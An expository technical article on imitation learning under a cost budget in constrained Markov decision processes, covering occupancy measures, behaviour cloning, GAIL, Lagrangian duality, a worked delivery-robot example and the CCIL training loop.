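# Imitation learning under a cost budget in constrained Markov decision processes

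## Copying an expert and limiting cost: the two problems being combined

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from recorded examples, called demonstrations. The expert who provides them may be a human driver or an existing controller. Engineers use the method when a behaviour is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. In constrained imitation learning, the learner must behave like the expert and also keep some measured cost, such as collisions or fuel, below a stated limit.

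Copying an expert and limiting cost can conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) points out that the expert may break the rules the designer wants the learner to follow. Demonstrations that are safe for the expert can also be unsafe for a learner with a different body, such as a robot learning to walk from recordings of people. If the expert is over budget, meaning its cost exceeds the limit, no learner can both copy it faithfully and stay within the limit.

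### The decision process, the cost and the budget

The usual model of the learner's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and the probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. An MDP normally also has a reward function r(s,a), whose total the agent tries to maximize. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action in each state.

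A cost function c(s,a) charges a number for taking action a in state s. The expected cost of a policy is the average total charge over a run:

J_c(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The budget d is the upper limit on J_c(π). Adding c and d to an MDP, and allowing only policies with J_c(π) ≤ d, gives a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A policy that meets the budget is called feasible, as is a budget that at least one policy can meet. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which studies a single controller that minimises one objective while keeping the others within limits. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) gives the general form, in which a feasible policy must satisfy m limits on m cost functions,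 but one of each is enough for most purposes.

The budget limits the average cost over runs, so a single run can exceed it. A limit on each action is a different and stricter constraint.

For example, suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes at the start of each run. The short route passes a hazard and has a cost of 10, while the long route has a cost of 0. The expert takes the short route in 80% of runs, so its expected cost is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The operator's budget is 3, which the expert exceeds by 5. The budget is still feasible, because a robot that always takes the long route has a cost of 0.

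### Why cost stays apart from reward

A limit on average cost is easier to specify than a penalty weight. An operator can require an average cost of at most 3. The alternative is to subtract the weighted cost from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP, but the weight that produces an average of 3 depends on everything else in the problem, and nobody knows it beforehand.

There is also the mathematical difficulty that the best policy satisfying a constraint may have to be random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, for a reward of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1. An agent on the right can only stay there, for a reward of 1. A second score, which must average at least 0, equals the reward except that moving right scores −1. Suppose that only the first step matters and that three quarters of runs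 start on the left. The best feasible policy then stays on the left with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5 on average. The only feasible deterministic policy always stays on the left and earns 0.25 on average.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may need a randomised one. Merging the two scores into one therefore cannot single out the right policy. At exactly the right weight, the randomised policy only ties with the deterministic ones, so a solver may return one of those instead. The post cites Altman's book for the need for randomness and for the result that, with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states.

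In imitation learning, the reward is unknown, so the learner works with a substitute built from the demonstrations during training. In adversarial methods this substitute keeps changing, so a fixed weight on cost would make the learner more cautious at some points in training than at others.

### Occupancy measures

Most of the theory treats a policy by way of the states and actions it visits. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the following definition of the occupancy measure of a policy:

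ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

ρ_π(s,a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The entries add up to 1/(1−γ), and some authors multiply by (1−γ) to get a probability distribution. For the robot's one decision, the expert's occupancy measure is 0.8 on the short way and 0.2 on the long way.

The definition pays off because expected cost becomes a plain weighted sum:

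J_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a)

As a function of the policy's parameters, expected cost can be badly behaved. As a function of ρ it is linear. The set of possible occupancy measures is simple too. A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a')

By conservation, the visits to each state equal the runs that start there plus the discounted flow into it. A cost budget adds one linear inequality to these equations.

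Policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, except in states the policy never reaches. Dividing each entry of ρ by its state's total recovers the policy: π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_a' ρ(s,a'). In those unreached states the division is 0/0, and any choice of action will do. Ho and Ermon take the correspondence from earlier work by Syed and colleagues, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a proof that shows the exception. The same proof shows that any policy with memory can be replaced by a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected cost, so it is enough to search over memoryless policies.

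### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, treats the demonstrations as a dataset with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model for the policy, choose a loss and minimise it. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated state-action pairs. The learner needs no reward and doesn't have to act during training.

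Its known weakness is that the data cover only the states the expert visited. A small slip takes the learner somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where a further slip is more likely, and the errors compound over the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound. If the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

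J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

where π_E is the expert's policy. One factor of T comes from the T chances to go wrong. The other is there because a learner that has gone wrong may pay the full cost on every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 the possible excess is 10 over a run of 100 steps, and 40 over a run of 200. Some problems do reach this quadratic growth.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger as a remedy. It runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. The excess cost then grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. But DAgger needs an expert who can answer, and often only recordings are available.

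*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behavior cloning with the log-likelihood loss can do much better than the quadratic bound. If the expert is deterministic, and the learner uses the same policy at every step and can represent the expert's policy, the gap between the learner and the expert grows only linearly with the length of the run. If the total reward per run also stays within a fixed range, the gap need not grow at all.

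Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied actions such as steering angles and motor torques. They proved that for some systems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, any smooth, deterministic learner makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in T. No change of algorithm helps if the learner has only demonstrations. Two things that can help are changing the form of the policy, for instance by having it commit to several actions at a time, and using demonstrations that spread widely enough over the states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies.

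This is a worst case, and not every continuous task resembles it. Foster and colleagues saw no growth with the length of the run on some tasks, including a simulated walker with continuous controls. Still, collisions and fuel use are mostly problems for machines with continuous controls, so the pessimistic result matters more here.

### Adversarial imitation

The other main approach compares the learner's whole pattern of visits with the expert's, so it directly penalizes the learner for straying from the expert's states. Most of the constrained methods derive from GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. They showed that these two steps together amount to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and that one can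 look for such a policy directly.

The learner is trained against a discriminator, a classifier D(s,a) that is itself trained to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. In Ho and Ermon's convention, D is near 1 for pairs that look like the learner's, and the learner's reward is −log D(s,a), which is high for pairs that look like the expert's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the learner. When the discriminator is optimal, its success at distinguishing the pairs measures, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures. This divergence measures how different the two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical.

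Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the expert with every size of dataset they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL's price is practice: the learner has to act in the environment about as much as it would if it were learning from a true reward, which is awkward when the thing to avoid is a collision. (A warning for readers of the original paper: Ho and Ermon write of a "cost function", but they mean the signal the learner receives from the discriminator, and no budget applies to it.)

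### Why neither method controls cost

Behaviour cloning's loss penalises a wrong action beside a hazard as much as a wrong action in an empty corridor. The discriminator in adversarial imitation learning classifies state-action pairs as the expert's or the learner's, but does not take the cost c(s,a) as an input. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) warns that maximising imitation accuracy alone can produce unsafe manoeuvres, especially when the model is too weak to clone the expert exactly.

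Even a perfect copy of an over-budget expert is over budget. If ρ_π equals ρ_πE, then J_c(π) equals J_c(π_E), so the robot that copies its expert perfectly has an expected cost of 8. Papadopoulos and Vouros also observe that a learner that matches occupancy measures visits high-cost pairs as often as the expert does. The bound of Ross and colleagues holds for any cost function with values between 0 and 1, including safety costs, but with ε = 0 it guarantees only that the learner's cost is no higher than the expert's, which may exceed d.

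Imperfect copying can be worse, because a small divergence from the expert does not guarantee a small difference in cost. A robot that takes the short way in 85% of runs is hard to tell from its expert, which takes it in 80%, and has an expected cost of 8.5. If the hazard cost 1,000 instead of 10, the extra five percentage points would add 50 to the expected cost without changing the divergence.

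Imitating an expert that respects a cost limit does not guarantee that the learned policy will respect it. In *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024) trained experts to respect cost limits on twelve simulated tasks, then ran standard imitation methods on ten demonstrations from each expert. GAIL exceeded the expert's cost on all twelve tasks, often while recovering more than 90% of the expert's reward. Behaviour cloning exceeded the expert's cost on seven.

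### What the designer knows

Methods that do take cost into account differ in how much the designer can tell them.

In one version of the problem, the designer can compute the cost c(s,a) and has chosen a budget d. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) study this version in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset*, aiming to learn policies for a range of prescribed limits from one set of demonstrations. Because d comes from outside the data, the expert may exceed it. Shao and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues set the limit below the cost of every expert run.

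Shao and colleagues consider a learner that is given the cost but not the budget. Their example is an electric vehicle whose sensors report battery level and temperature, but whose learner isn't told what range is safe. They use the expert's own average cost as the limit, requiring J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E), so the expert can never be over budget. For the delivery robot, the limit would be 8. If the expert was reckless, the rule allows the learner to be equally reckless.

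**Cost not given.** Here the demonstrations are the only evidence of what to avoid. Papadopoulos and Vouros assume that the demonstrator respects constraints that are never stated. Their learner collects a task reward while staying within a set distance of the demonstrated behaviour. The method depends on that assumption being true. Eight in ten of the delivery robot's demonstrations go past the hazard, so with no cost attached to them, the short route looks approved.

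## The constrained matching problem and the price of cost

When the designer knows the cost function c(s,a) and has chosen a budget d, the learner's task is to stay as close to the expert as the budget allows. In terms of occupancy measures, the task is to find a table of numbers ρ(s,a) ≥ 0 that solves

minimise D(ρ, ρ_E)

subject to Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d, and to the flow conditions in every state

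Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and D is a divergence, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is applied to both measures after they are scaled to probability distributions.

Shao and colleagues pose the same problem but set the limit d to the expert's own cost and add a bonus for randomness in the policy. Without that bonus, the exact solution is the expert, since a perfect copy has zero divergence and meets the limit. The constraint matters during training, while the learned policy is still an imperfect copy. If d is below the expert's cost, the constraint also changes the solution.

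### Why the problem is convex

A minimisation problem is convex if any mixture of two feasible points is also feasible, and the objective at the mixture is at most the same mixture of the two objective values. Every local minimum of such a problem is also a global minimum. The cost and the flow conditions are linear in ρ, so mixtures of feasible measures are feasible. The usual divergences are convex in ρ, so the problem is convex.

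The same problem is not convex in the policy. Suppose a hazard lies behind two successive left turns. A policy that always turns left reaches it in every run, and one that always turns right never does. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the hazard in a quarter of runs, although the average of their visit rates is a half. To average the visits, the learner can toss a coin at the start and follow one of the two policies throughout. Some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as this mixture. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "hidden convexity" for problems that become convex after a change of variables like this one, from policy to occupancy measure, and gives imitation as an example.

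The divergence in that example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(learner‖expert) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) log( ρ(s,a) / ρ_E(s,a) )

The divergence KL(learner ‖ expert) is infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does. But it gives the simplest solution, so most of the calculations below use it, with natural logarithms.

### The Lagrangian and its dual

The standard way to handle the budget is to replace it with a charge. The Lagrangian is

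L(ρ, λ) = D(ρ, ρ_E) + λ ( Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) c(s,a) − d ), with λ ≥ 0

The learner pays λ for each unit of cost above d and gets λ back for each unit below it. For a fixed λ, only the flow conditions remain as constraints. The dual function is the best total the learner can then reach:

g(λ) = min_ρ L(ρ, λ)

Every value of g is a lower bound on the divergence of every feasible learner, because a feasible learner has a cost of at most d and so the charge cannot raise its total above its divergence. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the highest bound. This search is easy in principle because g is the minimum of functions that are linear in λ, so it is concave for any D. The difference between the highest bound and the true minimum is the duality gap, and strong duality means that this gap is zero.

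For a convex problem, the usual sufficient condition for a zero duality gap is Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below d. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses this condition for problems that combine a reward with any continuous convex penalty on ρ. Some finite multiplier λ* then attains the highest bound. Imitation with KL(learner‖expert) has this form if the expert sometimes takes each action in each state, with log ρ_E as the reward and the negative entropy of ρ as the penalty.

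Under strong duality, the solution ρ* minimises L(ρ, λ*) and also satisfies complementary slackness:

λ* ( Σ_{s,a} ρ*(s,a) c(s,a) − d ) = 0

If the price λ* is positive, the learner's cost equals the budget. When the expert is within budget, λ* = 0 and the learner copies the expert. When the expert is over budget, the learner always uses the whole budget, because if any were left, it could mix in a few of the expert's runs and match the expert more closely without going over.

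### Solving the delivery robot's problem

The delivery robot's short and long routes cost 10 and 0, its expert takes the short one in 80% of runs, and the budget is 3. With one decision per run, the only flow condition is that the two probabilities add up to 1. For a fixed λ, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

ρ(a) = ρ_E(a) exp(−λ c(a)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ_a ρ_E(a) exp(−λ c(a))

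The learner multiplies each of the expert's probabilities by a factor that shrinks exponentially with cost, then rescales them to add up to 1. The budget allows the short route in at most 30% of runs, which means odds of 3 to 7. The expert's odds are 4 to 1. The factor exp(−10λ) must therefore be (3/7)/4, or about 0.107, so λ* is about 0.223. The divergence is

0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.583

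The dual function for this problem is g(λ) = −log Z(λ) − λd. At λ* it equals 1.253 − 0.670 = 0.583, which matches the earlier answer. Since g is a lower bound, no feasible learner can do better.

The slope of g at λ is the reweighted policy's expected cost minus the budget. At λ = 0 the slope is 5, the amount by which the expert exceeds the budget, and it reaches zero at λ*. The same calculation appears in work on language models, where a reference model replaces the expert and the learner also has a reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of reward minus harm weighted by λ, which reduces a search over policies to a search over λ. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that the dual's first derivative is a mean under the reweighted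 policy and its second derivative is a covariance.

Some algorithms add a small quadratic term in λ, with weight μ, to make the dual better behaved. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that this term makes the solution exceed the cost budget by μλ*. With μ = 1, the robot's cost would settle at about 3.21 instead of 3.

### What the choice of divergence changes

Any sensible divergence would give 30% with two routes, because the budget alone determines the answer, but the choice of divergence matters when there are more. Suppose there is also a middle route with a cost of 4, the budget is still 3, and the expert takes the middle and long routes in 10% of runs each. The table compares KL(learner‖expert) with the reverse divergence, KL(expert‖learner), which behaviour cloning minimises.

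| Route | Cost | Expert | Learner using KL(learner‖expert) | Learner using KL(expert‖learner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 80% | 23% | 27% |
| Middle | 4 | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| Long | 0 | 10% | 59% | 65% |

Both learners meet the budget exactly, but one takes the middle route more often than the expert and the other less often. The reverse divergence has a different reweighting rule, ρ(a) = ρ_E(a) / (ν + λc(a)), where the constant ν makes the probabilities add up to 1.

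The reverse form, KL(expert‖learner), has a practical advantage. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that their learner cannot compute KL(learner‖expert) because it has recordings of the expert but not the expert's action probabilities. It can use the recordings directly to estimate the part of KL(expert‖learner) that depends on the learner.

The exponential rule also fails for an expert that never varies. If the delivery robot's expert always takes the short route, multiplying by exp(−10λ) and rescaling still gives that route a probability of 100%. Every policy that meets the budget has infinite KL(learner‖expert), so this divergence cannot be used to rank them. The reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences stay finite, and both give the 30% solution.

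### The multiplier as a price

Let V(d) be the smallest divergence a learner can reach with budget d. For the two-route robot with KL(learner‖expert), the values are:

| Budget d | Learner's share of short route | λ* | V(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.223 | 0.583 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.358 | 1.146 |
| 0 | 0% | none finite | 1.609 |

The multiplier λ* is the rate at which V falls as the budget d increases, so dV/dd = −λ*. Raising the budget from 3 to 3.1 lowers the divergence from 0.583 to 0.561, a drop of 0.022, which matches the first-order estimate of 0.1 × 0.223 ≈ 0.022. The formula follows from the Lagrangian, in which d appears only in the term −λd. A small change in d also changes the learner's policy, but this has no first-order effect because the policy was already at a minimum of the Lagrangian.

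Each equal cut to the cost budget raises the minimum divergence V by at least as much as the previous cut, because V is a convex function of the budget. It is convex because a learner that mixes the solutions for two budgets meets the average budget with at most the average divergence. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses the same argument to prove strong duality for ordinary rewards. It mixes the occupancy measures of two policies to show that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the constraint limits.

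At a budget of exactly 0, no policy costs strictly less than the budget, so Slater's condition fails. The long route is still feasible, and g(λ) approaches the right value, 1.609, as λ grows. But no finite price makes the robot give up the short route entirely. An algorithm that raises λ until the cost reaches zero would never stop. (Budgets below 0 are infeasible here, and are a separate problem.)

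The price is in units of divergence per unit of cost, so a reported value of λ means little without the objective it came from. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the robot's price at a budget of 3 is about 0.052. The derivation in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) implies that GAIL's objective with an optimal discriminator is twice that divergence, minus log 4, so its price is about 0.105. At these prices, both objectives give the same policy as the KL divergence does at its price of 0.223. Papadopoulos and Vouros maximise a reward under a limit on divergence, so their multiplier is a price on departing from the expert.

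### From one decision to whole runs

For tasks with many steps, let C(τ) be the total undiscounted cost of a run τ, and let the divergence be the KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs. This divergence adds up the differences between the two policies' action probabilities in the states the learner visits, and it differs from the KL divergence between occupancy measures. It is still convex in ρ, because a convex penalty on action probabilities becomes a convex function of ρ, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show.

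If the dynamics are deterministic and every run starts in the same state, the reweighting rule extends directly:

P(τ) = P_E(τ) exp(−λ C(τ)) / Z(λ)

where P_E(τ) is the probability that the expert produces run τ. Choosing the actions is then the same as choosing the run, so some policy produces exactly this distribution. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the equivalent rule for rewards: the probability of a possible run is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

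With random dynamics, the rule can produce a distribution of runs that no policy can achieve. Suppose the short route has a 50% chance of costing 20 and otherwise costs nothing, so its average cost is still 10. The expert's runs are then 40% short and unlucky, 40% short and lucky, and 20% long. Reweighting whole runs to an average cost of 3 gives 15% unlucky, 57% lucky and 28% long. But the robot chooses only the route. If it takes the short route in 72% of runs to match these weights, half of those runs will be unlucky and its expected cost will be 7.2, more than twice the budget.

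The formula has reweighted the luck as well as the actions. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking, because an agent that believes it can influence the dynamics will discount unlikely disasters. That is a bad property in a method for controlling cost. The remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and optimise only the policy. For a run of fixed length, let W(s) be the smallest total of divergence and priced cost from state s to the end. Then

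π(a|s) = π_E(a|s) exp( −λ c(s,a) − E[W(s')] + W(s) )

W(s) = −log Σ_a π_E(a|s) exp( −λ c(s,a) − E[W(s')] )

where the expectation is over the next state s'. The calculation starts with W = 0 after the last step and works backwards. (W and π can then differ from step to step.) Reweighting whole runs amounts to replacing E[W(s')] with −log E[exp(−W(s'))], in which the luckiest outcomes dominate. With deterministic dynamics the two expressions are equal. In the example, the corrected rule charges the short route its average cost of 10 and returns to 30%.

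### What a neural network loses

The theory so far assumes that the learner can use any policy, but a neural network can represent only some policies. The set of occupancy measures it can produce may not be convex, in which case the duality gap can be positive.

In the extreme case, the robot can only follow deterministic policies. Its only feasible policy is then to always take the long route, which has a KL divergence of 1.609. The highest bound from the dual is 1.194, at λ = 0.139, so the gap is 0.415. At that λ, always taking the short route and always taking the long route have the same Lagrangian value. The robot always takes the short route when λ is lower and always takes the long route when it is higher, so no λ gives a cost of 3.

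Paternain and colleagues bound the gap for richer classes of policy. Suppose that for every policy, the network can represent one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. Then the dual value falls short of the best unrestricted reward by at most

(B₀ + λ_ε B₁) ε / (1−γ)

where B₀ and B₁ are limits on the size of the reward and the constrained quantity at each step, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a slightly tighter constraint. Errors accumulate over a run, which is why 1−γ appears in the denominator. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 can cost as much as B₀ + λ_ε B₁. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They made the policy coarser by merging neighbouring squares of the map, and the gap grew. With the coarsest maps the agent could not learn a successful policy.

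The bound is reassuring only if ε is small, and Paternain and colleagues concede that it may not be. Networks for continuous control usually output the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If that distribution is a bell curve over steering angles, it cannot put 30% of its weight on a left turn and 70% on a right turn with almost nothing in between. The theorem also concerns a reward, which is linear in ρ. Extending it to imitation requires a divergence that does not jump when ρ changes slightly, but KL(learner‖expert) can jump to infinity if the network gives any probability to an action the expert never takes.

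*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) obtains a bound of the same order, ε/(1−γ), for risk-averse constraints, under an additional assumption. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is positive even for unrestricted policies. In this example, the constraint must hold for every transition probability in a range, and the worst case depends on the policy, so cost is no longer linear in ρ. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

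### Why a fixed penalty weight is not enough

A designer who knew λ* could skip the dual problem and train with a fixed penalty. But λ* depends on the expert as well as on the budget, so finding it means solving the constrained problem. If the expert took the short route in 95% of runs instead of 80%, the right KL penalty weight would be 0.379. Keeping the old weight of 0.223 would give a learner that takes the short route in 67% of runs, at a cost of 6.7. Using 0.379 with the original expert would give a cost of 0.8 and an unnecessarily poor copy of the expert.

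Even at the right weight, the constrained solution may only tie with other policies, as in the earlier two-state example. With several constraints, the tie can extend to every policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal. If the agent earns 1 per step at the base and both sites have prices below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If one site's price is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site permanently. The correct prices are both 1, and at those prices every policy earns the same.

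A strictly convex objective removes such ties. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the problem with the correct price then has exactly the same solution as the constrained problem. KL imitation therefore has an advantage over reward maximisation, because the 30% policy is the robot's only optimum at λ = 0.223.

Adversarial imitation loses this advantage whenever it holds the discriminator fixed, because the learner then maximises an ordinary reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) proves that for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the objective. In the robot example, when the learner takes the short route in 30% of runs, GAIL's optimal discriminator gives a reward of 1.299 for the short route and 0.251 for the long one. GAIL's price of 0.105 lowers the short route's reward by 1.048, so both routes are then worth 0.251. A learner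 trained against this fixed reward and price could settle on any mixture of the two routes, including always taking the short one at a cost of 10.

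## Training an adversarial imitator with a cost penalty

In practice, adversarial methods keep training the discriminator while they adjust the policy and the price of cost. Shao and colleagues published pseudocode for one such algorithm, CCIL (Cost-Constrained Lagrangian), which extends GAIL. It looks for a saddle point of

E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s,a))] + λ ( J_c(π) − d ) − βH(π)

Training minimises this expression over the policy π and maximises it over the discriminator D and the multiplier λ ≥ 0. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and β is a fixed weight. CCIL sets d to the expert's average cost, but the loop works with any d.

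| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a state | a probability for each action |
| Discriminator | a state-action pair | a number between 0 and 1, near 1 if the pair looks like the learner's |
| Cost function | a state-action pair | a charge, either 0 or 1 in CCIL's experiments |
| Reward value network | a state | the imitation reward to expect from there on |
| Cost value network | a state | the cost to expect from there on |
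| Multiplier update | the learner's average cost and the budget | a new price λ |

In theory, solving the dual problem requires finding the best policy for each λ before updating λ, which would take a complete reinforcement learning run each time. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead alternate single gradient steps on the policy and on λ, and CCIL takes a similar shortcut.

### One iteration

**Collecting runs.** The current policy acts in the environment for 2,000 time steps. The algorithm records the states, the actions and the costs.

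**Updating the discriminator.** A gradient step raises the average of log D over the learner's new pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's pairs. *Cost Constrained Imitation Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, puts this step before the policy update. The 2024 pseudocode puts it after, so the policy learns from rewards given by the previous iteration's discriminator.

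**Computing the reward.** Each recorded pair earns GAIL's usual reward, −log D(s,a).

**Fitting the value networks.** One network learns to predict the total reward from each state onward, and the other learns to predict the total cost, both by least squares. The cost network matters most when costs are rare. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, note that driving benchmarks usually assign a cost to a collision only when it happens, so a car approaching a barrier receives no cost signal beforehand. A cost network can learn to predict the collision's cost from those earlier states.

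**Combining the advantages.** The advantage of an action is the total to expect after taking it, minus the total to expect from that state on average. CCIL estimates one advantage for reward, A_r, and one for cost, A_c, from the recorded runs and the two networks' predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains how to read the signs: a positive cost advantage marks an action that costs more than is usual in that state, so training should make it rarer. The policy therefore learns from

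A_r(s,a) − λA_c(s,a)

Because advantages are linear in the reward, subtracting λ times the cost advantage from the imitation advantage gives the advantage for the single reward −log D − λc. Two separate networks predict the imitation and cost totals, and λ is used only in the final subtraction, so their predictions don't go out of date when λ changes, as a single network's predictions of the combined total would. *Constraint Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues) uses the same arrangement to weigh a robot's task against the style of its demonstrations.

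Some related methods train the policy to minimise λ times the cost network's output directly, which can let errors in that network grow unchecked. In tests for *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), the predicted cost of one such method fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and the learner's performance collapsed. Forbidding predictions below zero fixed this. CCIL is probably less vulnerable to the problem because its advantages also use the costs recorded in fresh runs.

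**Updating the policy.** CCIL uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which looks for the new policy π that maximises

E [ (π(a|s) / π_k(a|s)) (A_r(s,a) − λA_c(s,a)) ] + βH(π)

where the average is over pairs collected with the old policy π_k. The ratio reweights the old data to estimate how well the new policy would do. This estimate is reliable only for a similar policy, so TRPO also caps the average KL divergence between the two. Ho and Ermon chose TRPO for GAIL because the cap keeps noise in the gradient from throwing the policy off course. (The CCIL pseudocode prints the entropy of the old policy, which is a constant and would have no effect. The objective calls for the new policy's entropy.)

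**Updating the price.** The algorithm compares the average cost of the new runs, J_k, with the budget:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α(J_k − d) )

where α is a step size. CCIL's printed update leaves out the floor at zero, although the derivation requires λ ≥ 0. Without the floor, a long stretch below budget would make λ negative, and the learner would then earn a bonus for incurring cost. Tetteh and Fleming set any negative λ back to zero after each update. The tests for *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* adjusted log λ instead, which keeps λ positive automatically.

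The constraint in the CCIL paper uses discounted cost, but the pseudocode compares undiscounted totals per run, so CCIL enforces its limit on undiscounted cost. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 51 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of only about 5.

### The delivery robot's iteration

Suppose the robot currently takes the short route in 85% of runs and its expert takes it in 80%. The routes cost 10 and 0, the stated budget is 3, and λ and α are both 0.01.

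For each route, a fully trained discriminator outputs the learner's share divided by the sum of the learner's and expert's shares. That gives 0.85/1.65 ≈ 0.515 for the short route and 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.429 for the long one. The rewards are therefore 0.663 and 0.847, respectively. Under the current policy, the average reward is 0.691 and the average cost is 8.5.

| Route | A_r | A_c | A_r − λA_c |
|---|---|---|---|
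| Short | −0.028 | 1.5 | −0.043 |
| Long | 0.156 | −8.5 | 0.241 |

Both advantages favour the long route, since the robot takes the short route more often than the expert does. The policy step therefore makes the long route more likely. The cost is 5.5 over budget, so λ rises from 0.01 to 0.065. If the budget were the expert's cost of 8, the excess would be 0.5 and λ would rise only to 0.015.

That calculation uses the plain step in CCIL's pseudocode. According to the paper's text, the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Its first step is therefore the same length whether the excess is 5.5 or 0.5.

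### A reward that moves

In ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, the environment supplies both the reward and the cost, and only the policy and λ change. In adversarial imitation, the reward changes too, because each policy update alters the data that the discriminator learns from. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as a "drifting non-stationary reward process".

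The table below gives the delivery robot's rewards under a fully trained discriminator. The last column is the value of λ at which the two routes are worth the same.

| Learner's share of short route | Reward, short | Reward, long | λ at which the routes tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.847 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| 30% | 1.299 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
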